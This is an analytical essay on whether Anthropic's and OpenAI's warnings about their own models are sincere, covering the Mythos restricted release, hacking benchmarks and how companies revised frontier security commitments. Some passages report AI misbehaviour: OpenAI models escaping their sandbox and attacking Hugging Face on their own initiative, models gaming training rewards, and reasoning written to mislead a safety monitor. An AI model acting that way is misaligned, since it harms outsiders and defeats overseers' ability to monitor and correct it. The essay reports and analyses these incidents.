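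In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but calls the result frightening instead of wonderful. He was writing about academics and journalists, but others have since applied the term to AI companies that warn about their own products. The term is a useful caution for critics, because someone who wants to ban a model because it can hack anything is repeating a sales claim. But it can't be used to determine whether a particular claim is inflated.

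The best-known accusation came in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending rules to a company's own advantage. Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

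Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

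This is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 was meant to hurt startups, but a weaker one to the suspicion that Anthropic gains from regulation in general. Anthropic already published a safety protocol, so the law required little new work from it, while a large competitor without a protocol would have had to write one.

The argument resumed in August 2026, as *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports. Sacks, who had left his White House role by then, predicted long queues of models waiting for an agency's approval. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business difficult for AI companies. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. He blamed the public's hostility on a lack of trust and said the industry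 had not yet delivered on its big promises.

Sacks's and Baker's complaints are in tension, because warnings are a poor way to sell AI if they drive away the public and make data centres harder to build. Both could still be right if the warnings harm the whole industry but harm Anthropic less than its rivals.

Lobbying for regulation is also weak evidence about whether a company's warnings are sincere, because a company that wanted to block competitors and one that feared the technology would both ask for rules.

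### What Anthropic gained by restricting Mythos

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is a better test, because Anthropic made specific claims and gave something up to act on them. Its warning first became public by accident, when a draft blog post leaked through a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the draft, Anthropic predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

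The official announcement came on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also predicted that other developers would soon have similar models and that the consequences "could be severe".

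For many flaws that software makers had not yet fixed, Anthropic published only a hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't help attackers, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April, and then check the claims.

Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

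These sums were small for Anthropic. By May its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Kahn, so $100 million was about 19 hours of revenue. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value if its prices were above the cost of running the model. Anthropic gave up more money by not selling Mythos to everyone else, but outsiders can't estimate how much without knowing how many customers it had enough computing power to serve. By June, ordinary customers could use Claude Fable 5, a related model that refuses more often to build attacks.

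In return, Anthropic got a great deal of attention. Two weeks after the announcement, SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026) called Mythos the most widely discussed AI product that had not been fully released. Concern about Mythos and recent break-ins had also led to a White House meeting between Anthropic's chief executive and the Treasury Secretary. Once the credits ran out, the partners would also pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

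It is harder to show that the warning increased sales. By August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. But it had also grown sevenfold in the nine months before October 2025, before Mythos existed. The publicity may have helped, because growth was slightly faster in 2026 even though fast growth is harder to sustain from a higher base. Kahn attributes the growth partly to strong demand for Anthropic's programming tools.

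Warnings can also hurt the company that gives them. In June the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison suspected that officials hadn't understood the difference between Fable and the more dangerous Mythos. If he is right, Anthropic lost sales of Fable because it had convinced people that Mythos was dangerous.

OpenAI was planning a similar restricted release when Anthropic announced Mythos, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The plan alone doesn't show whether the two competitors had independently seen the same danger or both expected exclusivity to impress customers.

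### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

Anthropic claimed a leap in finding flaws and in building exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. The outside evidence is much stronger for the leap in building exploits.

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave seven models two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. They first switched off standard defences, such as placing a program at an unpredictable position in memory, then repeated the successful attacks with those defences on. The table shows how many tasks the four best models solved.

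| Model | Flag captured by any route | Flag captured through the intended flaw | Still successful with defences on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos solved more than ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model when Mythos was announced, which supports the claim of a leap. Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends on the scoring, since Mythos solved 31% more tasks through the intended flaw but only 8% more by any route. Ordinary defences stopped 71% of the attacks by Mythos that would otherwise have succeeded, so it solved only 5% of all tasks with those defences in place. That success rate is low for any one flaw, but an attacker can try many flaws.

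The benchmark is not fully independent. Academics designed it, but the paper has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic helped run the Mythos tests. A Claude model was the only judge of whether Mythos had used the intended flaw. When researchers compared this judge with human experts, it wrongly approved 2 of the 28 attacks that had used a different flaw. An error rate of that size would have added about five tasks to Mythos's 157, too few to change the conclusion.

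The British government's AI Security Institute, which had no product to promote, tested Mythos's hacking abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, by the institute's estimate. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

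Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, although even one success shows that the model could finish the simulation. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. A newer version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

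Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people who had called the two models equal had relied on results from an early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

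Epoch was less sure about finding flaws. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the average for 2025. But these organisations were also searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's $100 million in credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked its code with several AI tools before Mythos was used on it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and its code was unusually well checked, so Mythos may have had little left to find.

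Anthropic's publicity drew attention to the less certain half of its claim. "Thousands of flaws" makes a better headline than progress in building exploits, but the company was most worried about exploit-building, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic. On launch day, the head of Anthropic's hacking research also told Axios that Mythos could find "tens of thousands" of flaws, but this was a prediction. The company's announcement said it had found thousands.

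In July, Anthropic published better evidence that Mythos could find what experts had missed. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to the news site PostQuantum.com.

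The withdrawal of HAWK is convincing because its designers had good reason to defend their work if they could. It is limited evidence of danger because nobody was using HAWK yet, and finding a mathematical weakness is different from breaking into a company's network. Anthropic also chose which success to announce, so the case shows what the model can do at its best but not how often it succeeds.

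An AI model's skill in tests doesn't show how much harm criminals will do with it. In September Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argued in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that most attackers had not adopted generative AI, because older automated tools were faster and good enough. He blamed the impression of an AI crime wave mainly on security vendors. One example was PromptLock, which news sites called the first AI-powered ransomware before it turned out to be a university research project.

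Hutchins's claim about adoption was out of date within three months. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", which supports Hutchins's view that familiar defences still work.

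The finding also supports part of Anthropic's April warning, since AI made attacks easier within months, as the company had predicted. But the attackers mostly combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, so they apparently didn't need a model like Mythos.

On 1 December the NCSC used stronger language in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated attack, which contained no planted flaws. The agency's two statements are compatible, because the first describes what criminals were doing and the second describes what the best models can do in a test.

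Anthropic's most alarming prediction, of severe harm to economies and national security, remains hard to test, because if little harm follows a restricted release, the company can credit the restriction and critics can say there was never much danger. As a rough comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly with filters, and Epoch notes that no catastrophe followed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, those filters blocked every attempt at an exploit under ordinary prompting. Anthropic might therefore have been able to release Mythos more widely with similar filters. But nobody in those tests tried to get around the filters, as real attackers would.

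### Whether the companies believe their warnings

Employees' fears are some of the best evidence that the warnings are sincere. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

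One worry was that models learn to cheat when training rewards them for passing tests. Another was that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, so that monitors miss what the models are doing. Both worries are credible given the earlier incidents, in which OpenAI's training rewarded a model for exploiting a flaw in a task and Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

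Mills's sources said the danger was not overblown, and several thought executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. If the public warnings were a sales technique that staff saw through, we would expect employees to tell reporters privately that the danger was exaggerated.

Her sources are anonymous, though, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who aren't. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of the staff of two large companies. Many employees own shares, so they benefit if people believe their company's models are extraordinarily powerful. But a report that the company may be unable to sell its best model is unlikely to raise the share price.

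Employees' beliefs also aren't the same as executives' beliefs. The sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety. That could mean the executives don't believe the warnings, or that they believe them and would take the risk anyway.

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Dario Amodei was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, when he worked at Google and had not yet co-founded Anthropic. Neither man can have invented his concern about AI to sell a product that came years later, although his views may have changed since.

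Costly actions are better evidence than statements, but only if a company that didn't believe its own warnings would be unlikely to take the same actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. A sincere company would restrict a powerful model 80% of the time, and an insincere one would do so 60% of the time for the publicity. Seeing the restriction should then raise the estimate of sincerity only from 50% to 57%. If the restriction were so expensive that an insincere company would impose it just 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 89%. The benefits of an action to the company therefore matter as much as its cost.

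The Mythos restriction is closer to the first case, since it brought Anthropic attention and influence. Amodei says in his statement that Anthropic also gave up significant short-term revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. But that policy also suits the US government, an important customer, and makes it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed some training for security reasons, which is expensive and makes poor advertising, but they did much of this after embarrassing incidents.

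Each of these actions could have a selfish explanation. But together with the employees' fears and the early statements, they make it unlikely that the leaders of these companies think the danger is made up. This evidence shows much less about how much money or speed those leaders would give up to reduce the danger.

The main evidence that the warnings are marketing is the companies' own carelessness. OpenAI tested a persistent hacking model without monitoring its reasoning, and outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One might reasonably suspect that people who were really afraid would have been more careful.

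A company can believe a danger is real and still spend too little on preventing it, because other people would bear most of the harm. A team that never discussed the risk can also be careless, whatever the chief executive believes. Poor security is therefore better evidence that warnings don't reliably change a company's behaviour than that the warnings are insincere.

### When the warning is a confession

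A warning is harder to judge when a company is reporting its own failure. After OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in, the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to "treat it as marketing until it is independently corroborated". The center, which monitors threats for the SANS Institute, reasoned that a story about a model escaping and hacking another company also shows off the model's power.

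In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, published a day after OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) disputed the claim that the incident was a marketing stunt. He had counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of it. He argued that a stunt would have required Hugging Face to take part, since Hugging Face had reported the attack before anyone knew who was behind it.

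Willison's argument shows that the attack was real. It can't confirm the rest of OpenAI's story, because Hugging Face could not see how the models had escaped from OpenAI's systems or what they were trying to do. Checking those details required the records that METR and a Redwood Research investigator read in August.

Those records confirmed that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack on their own initiative, but showed that OpenAI had not fully explained why. The July announcement also detailed the models' capabilities but omitted the warning signs that staff had seen weeks earlier.

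SANS's advice was therefore sensible in July, and its condition has since been met for the main facts. The capability was real, but the first account was selective in a way that made the incident look more like a demonstration of powerful models and less like a series of management mistakes.

An embarrassing disclosure can also be good publicity, because customers judge a company's models and its management separately. A bank may be alarmed that OpenAI lost control of a model and still want that model to test the bank's defences. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the market research company Forrester, describes AI developers' reports of criminals misusing their products as marketing, because the reports show customers that the developer detected and stopped the misuse. Forrester also warns that security teams who dismiss these reports miss useful information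 that only the developers have.

Forrester's explanation fits the break-ins of 2026 less well. In a misuse report the developer catches somebody else, but OpenAI was responsible for the Hugging Face attack and noticed it late. Anthropic's incidents were even less useful as advertising, because its models mostly used basic methods. In September Anthropic also withdrew its more favorable explanation and described its models as reckless, which would not help sell them.

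A disclosure is also better evidence of candour when the company could have stayed silent. OpenAI had little choice by 21 July, because Hugging Face might soon have traced the attack itself. Anthropic could more easily have stayed silent, because the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. However, it disclosed nine days after OpenAI, when admitting to such an incident had become less damaging.

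## Security promises compared with what companies did

Frontier safety policies contain promises to have particular protections ready by a particular point. Keeping such a promise can require a developer to spend a lot of money or slow down, whereas it can warn people about AI with little sacrifice. The companies' actions when they reached those points are therefore some of the best evidence of how much money and speed they will give up for security.

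### What the policies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and found that 11 cover the protection of model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI tie their deadlines for security measures to model capabilities rather than dates. For instance, if a model becomes able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, the developer should have a matching level of protection in place.

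Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 security standard aims to stop criminals, industrial spies and most other thieves, but not states that target Anthropic specifically. The standard resembles RAND's SL3, but Anthropic wrote it and decides whether the company has met it.

The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and the other companies' policies of 2025.

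| Developer | Protection of model weights | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | At least its existing ASL-3 protections; roughly SL4 only as a recommendation to the industry | ASL-3 already; no deadline for SL4 |
| OpenAI | A "High" standard, with a stricter "Critical" one still to be written | During development, once a model reaches the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability, as recommendations | When a model reaches the capability |
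| Meta | Covered, but without a RAND level | At its risk thresholds; Meta would stop development if it couldn't reduce a critical risk |
| xAI | Covered, but without a RAND level | At thresholds that xAI "may utilize" |

When security deadlines depend on a model's capabilities, a company doesn't have to guard a weak model as if it were dangerous. But these deadlines work badly for protections that take a long time to put in place, because a model can reach the threshold before the company has finished the building or obtained the chips they require.

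Three of the companies have also left themselves room to do less if their competitors do. Anthropic said in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it might lower its requirements if another developer went ahead without similar ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. OpenAI has a similar clause, under which it would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind says that whether it adopts its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

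Companies mostly check their own protections. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the protections are good enough. About once a year, outsiders review whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the protections work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds outside reviews of the company's risk reports. These reviews are required only if a trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

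### How Anthropic narrowed its standard

In May 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4, the first model it would protect under ASL-3. On 14 May it changed a footnote about insiders, and eight days later it announced that the ASL-3 protections were in place.

| | Until 13 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk to reduce | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders left out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
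| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights |

The new definition of "sophisticated" depends only on access, although the word suggests unusual skill. An ordinary engineer who could request an hour's access to the right system would count. ASL-3 therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

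Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger that ASL-3 addresses. For weapons, it mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft, and it said that relatively few employees might be able to steal the model. For automated AI research, it worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

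The argument about weapons is reasonable if an employee steals a model for personal use. But an employee could also publish the weights, and then a single theft would give everyone a model without safeguards.

If theft hardly matters at the AI research threshold, it is hard to see why Anthropic required ASL-3 security there at all. A competitor or a foreign state could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

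Criminals often break into companies by taking over an employee's account. Critics argued that if Anthropic couldn't stop an employee with access from taking the weights, it might also fail to stop a criminal using that employee's computer, even though it still promised under ASL-3 to stop criminals. They also asked how many employees the exemption covered.

Anthropic had narrowed its promise, but that does not necessarily mean it had weakened its protection. In October 2024, it published plans for several measures against people with access, including temporary permissions, approval by a second person and fake model weights to catch intruders (Anthropic, 2026). By May 2025, it had begun to require two people to approve sensitive actions. Such measures make theft by an insider harder, even if the company no longer promises that they are enough.

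### A correction or a retreat

A company that finds it can't keep a promise should say so publicly and explain why. Anthropic did part of this by publishing the new wording, a comparison with the old version and its reasons. But it called the change "a minor revision" and argued that the protection was unnecessary, not that it was infeasible.

Anthropic had reissued the policy with the old wording six weeks earlier. None of the reasons it gave in May depended on anything it had learned during those six weeks.

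Anthropic may have met the old standard throughout, because the policy allowed temporary measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, if they gave the same level of assurance. But if the company could comfortably meet that standard, it had little reason to change it that week. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged compliance with the policy and also proposed changes to it, which the board had to approve.

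The company seems to have backed away from this promise more because it was inconvenient than because it was impossible to keep. This probably added little risk, since models in 2025 were much less dangerous than those of 2026.

The exemption was also wider than many readers had assumed. In November 2025, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres. ASL-3 promised protection against corporate espionage, but an executive at one of these companies could order staff to copy the weights from a server in the company's own building. Habryka argued that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its policy.

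Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 everywhere it ran its models. He later said that the May change dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said that this kind of theft was outside the policy's scope, because he took "insider" to include people at partner companies who had authorised access.

Habryka had discussed the wording with about 5 to 15 people and had met nobody outside Anthropic who read it that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He cited a US government definition of insider threats to support his reading, but said he would push for clearer wording.

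The theft Habryka described is unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would attempt one within a year, and he didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. The more serious problem is that six months after Anthropic said it had met ASL-3, informed readers still disagreed about which attackers the standard was supposed to stop.

### From commitments to recommendations

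Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which should stop states from stealing it. Anthropic had described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

The new policy made security at roughly SL4 for such a model a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it would promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* noted that the company had previously presented some of them as its own commitments.

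Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended dropping the pledge to stop training if safeguards weren't ready. In an interview quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

By this account, Anthropic was making a trade-off. Its reasoning has some merit, because if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace of development. That is a reason not to halt training when a protection is late, but a much weaker reason not to promise to spend enough to have the protection ready on time. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to promise the parts of SL4 that depend on chip makers or governments, but not the parts it controls.

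The new recommendations also cover the insiders whom Anthropic exempted in 2025. Under these recommendations, once AI can automate research, developers should ensure that even the employees with the most access, including the chief executive, can't use it to cause a catastrophe.

The new policy is more candid in some ways. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. It also admits, more directly than most developers' statements do, that such work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

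### OpenAI's unfinished standard

OpenAI also loosened a rule, although long before the rule applied to any of its models. In the first version of its policy, OpenAI said it would continue developing a model only if the risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, which excluded the next level, "critical". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this ceiling with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while developing a model with Critical capabilities.

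The two rules are more similar than they appear, because both let development continue if the safeguards work well enough. The bigger problem was that OpenAI hadn't decided on those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, pointed out that the company had yet to specify its response to Critical capabilities.

Sixteen months after the rewrite, OpenAI's models reached the Critical threshold for hacking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It used the time to strengthen its safeguards and prepare a new version of the policy.

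Anthropic changed its standard just before it had to meet it, whereas OpenAI had not finished writing one. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold itself, so it knew it would need a standard. Detailed rules for abilities that no model has yet are difficult to write, and some would have been wrong. But a rough plan would have been a small burden compared with delaying the company's largest training run, so the unfinished standard seems closer to neglect than to a technical limit.

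### Pauses and other costly acts

From July 2026 onwards, both companies took steps that cost them time or exposed them to criticism.

| Act | Length | Outside confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in | Some research had resumed by 26 August | METR's assessment didn't cover OpenAI's remedies |
| OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Announced in August, while it strengthened safeguards | Relies on OpenAI's statement |
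| Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations | Began on 23 July; outside tests restarted by the end of August | Relies on Anthropic's statement |
| Anthropic delayed some higher-risk training | Several weeks | Relies on Anthropic's statement |
| OpenAI gave METR access to records | Covered behaviour from 26 June to 13 July | METR published its findings |
| Anthropic gave METR broader access | Initially eight weeks | METR doesn't appear to have published findings yet |

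The two OpenAI pauses may overlap. Outsiders can't easily judge what OpenAI gave up in either one, because they don't know when the training would otherwise have started or whether OpenAI used the same computers for something else. A developer could make claims about pauses easier to check by publishing the planned and actual start dates for training.

OpenAI's pause in its largest training run is still the best sign that a frontier safety policy can hold back training. The company had promised safeguards during the development of any model with Critical capabilities, and it paused the run when it needed better safeguards. But the pause came a few weeks after a serious public failure, so the policy may not have been the main reason.

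Halting evaluations sets a developer back less than halting training. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, but during the halt it learned less about how dangerous its new ones were. Stopping the tests was still sensible because they had been harming outsiders.

A company that lets in outside investigators takes a risk, because it can't be sure what they will find. METR's report on OpenAI contradicted part of the company's first explanation, which makes the access more convincing as a sign of good faith. But the terms of access matter a great deal. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review of its risk report, but its 2026 policy promises that formal reviewers may publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

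Calls for slower development are the easiest of these signals to send. Anthropic has promised to delay its work, if necessary, when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Rescorla considers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google roughly tied for the lead, so this promise is unlikely to apply soon. When Mills reported in November 2026 that employees feared their companies' strongest models were unsafe, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Neither statement committed the company to anything outsiders could check.

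### What a false claim can cost

Breaking a promise about security damages a company's reputation and may also break the law. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

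The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. An inquiry isn't a finding that either company deceived anyone. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, so an inquiry alone gives a company reason to be careful about its claims.

Deception law doesn't fit these failures well because it mainly protects customers from claims that mislead them about something important to their decisions. Much of the harm from a stolen or escaped model falls on people who never bought anything from the developer. The harm to Hugging Face, for example, didn't come from relying on a promise about OpenAI's sandboxes.

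California's SB 53 addresses the promises more directly by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, in the law's words as quoted by METR, "comply with" it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its August 2026 rate.

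Developers can also choose which promises to put in the document that the law covers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's older policy remains the basis for its internal practices, including those that go beyond the law. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in separate documents. A company could therefore make its most ambitious promises outside the document that the law covers, although the FTC could still treat a false statement in either document as deceptive.

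The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Under its AI Act, it can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in revenue. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the act. According to METR, signatories must define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached.

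That requirement is useful because both Anthropic and OpenAI had put off similar work. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level before it developed models at the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised it for releasing Claude Opus 4 without keeping that promise. Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, as Anthropic had argued, but a company can still describe the next danger it expects and how it would respond.

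If the law punishes only false claims about security, companies may respond by promising less. A regulator can disprove "two people must approve every request for access" much more easily than "we take strong precautions", so a cautious lawyer will prefer the second. A minimum standard avoids this problem because a company has to meet it whatever it has promised.

### Whether enforced standards changed practice elsewhere

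Other industries have had such standards for decades. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and conducted 17 interviews with experts. Regulators and industry groups set up the regimes because they believed market forces alone wouldn't produce enough security.

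Researchers found that four things determine how well a regime works: capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied and security gaps were more common. This suggests that enforcement changes what companies do.

However, the evidence is qualitative. The study compares a few regimes that arose under different political conditions, and their effectiveness could be evaluated only in some cases. The study can't show how many breaches the rules prevented, and a company can comply with a rule without becoming much more secure.

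Mitch and colleagues also rated four ways of governing AI security. The ratings are their judgements, not measured results.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
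| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had someone in charge, fairly detailed requirements and an estimate that security and related work would take up 5–10% of employees. But Anthropic did most of the verification itself, and no outsider could penalise it for falling short. RAND's findings suggest that a company is likely to weaken a standard like this when it becomes inconvenient, which is roughly what Anthropic did in May 2025.

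If companies in other industries adopted protections only once they could be punished for lacking them, lack of technology wasn't what had held them back. The same is probably true of most SL2 and SL3 protections at AI companies, and of the SL4 measures that some developers already use. It is less true of the strongest protections, because some need technology, such as secure chips, that couldn't be ready by next year even if a regulator required it. A legal deadline several years away could still make developers start the work.

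Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could favour large companies over small ones and give an advantage to foreign developers who don't have to follow them. For the companies it covers, though, a common rule would remove the reason Anthropic gave for turning its commitments into recommendations. A developer that left out an available protection could no longer say that its competitors were free to do the same.
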